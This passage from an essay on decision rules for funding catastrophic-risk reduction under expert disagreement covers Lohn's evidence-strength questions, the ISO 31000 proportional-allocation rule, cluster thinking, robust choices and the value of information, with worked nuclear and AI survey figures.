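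Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, takes a position between the two sides. He would still ask experts for probabilities, but would also ask them separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But the star you have seen only shows that the chance is at least 1/6, and the two blanks only show that it is at most 4/6. The gap between those two numbers measures how much you don't know.

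Two experts may both say 25% when one has strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely and the other has almost no evidence either way. A government might act on the first expert's estimate but pay for research after hearing the second's.

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined confidence is 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. He acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that experts may be no more accurate about the strength of evidence than about probabilities. His two extra questions seem worth asking, but a funder would still need a rule for choosing between, for example, a measure that would remove between 1 and 2 percentage points of risk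 and one that would remove between 0 and 5.

### Rules that need less precise numbers

The rule that requires the least accuracy from experts is to use only their ranking of the options. In trials of social policies, the average forecast of 30 experts usually showed which of two policies was better, even though forecasters often exaggerated the effects. In the nuclear survey, two groups whose estimates of the baseline risk differed fivefold both ranked the crisis network first for funding.

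If the projects' costs differ, though, people have to rank them by risk reduction per dollar, which requires judging how large the reductions are. A funder also can't tell from a ranking when to move from the first project to the second.

Another rule is to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, which advises this. Taken literally, the rule ignores how easy each risk is to reduce. If $100 million would cut a 20% risk by 0.1 percentage points or a 5% risk by 1 percentage point, the first risk would still get four times as much money.

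The ISO rule makes more sense if returns diminish. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a risk removes *a* percentage points, and that spending is currently *x*. The next dollar then removes an amount proportional to *a*/*x*. In the best allocation, this amount is equal for every risk, since otherwise moving a dollar from one risk to another would reduce the total further. Spending on each risk should therefore be proportional to its *a*. If each doubling removes the same share of every baseline risk, *a* is proportional to the baseline and the ISO rule is exactly right.

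The ISO rule, which divides money in proportion to baseline risk, goes wrong when some risks are harder to reduce than others. In the AI survey, the baselines for dangerous capabilities and environmental harm were 21.5% and 17%, so the rule would split money between them 56 to 44. If the experts had imagined equal effort against both risks, their estimated reductions of 9.5 and 5 percentage points would suggest a 66 to 34 split. Both splits give each risk a substantial share, and the difference between them is modest given how uncertain the reductions are.

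This applies to everyone's combined spending. A small donor would do more good by giving everything to whichever risk has the least money compared with its proper share.

Some funders spread their efforts for a different reason. A comment on *The best cause will disappoint you* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, on what he calls cluster thinking, which limits the weight of any single uncertain argument. An argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another then gets no more weight than an argument that it is 10 times as promising. Suppose a funder gives the first argument a 1% chance of being right and otherwise considers the causes equal. An ordinary expected value calculation makes the favoured cause about 1,000 times as good. With a limit of 10, it is only 1.09 times as good, so the funder would probably support both. The limit protects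 funders from being talked into something absurd, but it is arbitrary, and they could forgo a great deal of good if the argument is right.

A funder can also look for a measure that does fairly well whoever is right, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The nuclear figures show that this rule can be ambiguous. Suppose that either the experts' or the superforecasters' products in the first table are correct.

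| Funder's choice | Loss if the experts are right | Loss if the superforecasters are right |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 0.025 points (17% of the best result) | none |
| Failsafe reviews | none | 0.009 points (75% of the best result) |

The reviews are the safer choice if losses are measured in percentage points, because the worst possible loss is smaller, but the network is safer if losses are measured as a share of what the money could have achieved. Averaging the two groups' figures favours the reviews, because the experts' numbers are so much larger that they largely determine the average. A funder who wants to treat both groups as equals has to decide whether to give equal weight to their numbers or to their preferences.

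Gathering more information first may be better than following any of these rules. Karger and colleagues argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even modest improvements in forecasting, limited to the next one to five years, would save a massive number of lives in expectation. But information saves lives only if it changes what somebody does, and its value can be surprisingly small.

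Suppose the funder with $500 million thinks each group is equally likely to be right. Failsafe reviews are then the better choice, with an expected reduction of 0.0765 points. If the funder could learn which group was right before choosing between the reviews and the network, the expected reduction would rise to 0.081 points. If the benefit is proportional to spending, learning this is worth at most about $28 million, or 6% of the budget. Resolving the disagreement would therefore hardly improve the choice between these two policies, even though the groups' estimates of what the money would achieve differ by a factor of between 10 and 50.

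This information would be worth more if the funder had a good alternative outside nuclear policy. Suppose the same money was certain to remove 0.05 points of some equally bad risk. That would reduce risk less than the reviews if the experts are right, but more than either nuclear policy if the superforecasters are right. The average reduction with perfect information would then rise to 0.1 points, and the information would be worth up to about $118 million. Research on the size of a risk is therefore more valuable to people choosing between causes than to people who have already picked one.

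The funder also has to be able to get the information. No study will soon show whether the chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 is 5% or 1%, but that question accounts for only part of the 50-fold disagreement about failsafe reviews. The groups differ by a factor of 10 in how they judge the risk and the reviews, and by a factor of five in how far they think $500 million would go toward persuading governments to conduct them. A funder could start testing whether governments can be persuaded for a few million dollars, by campaigning in one or two nuclear-armed states and seeing whether officials there agree to a review.
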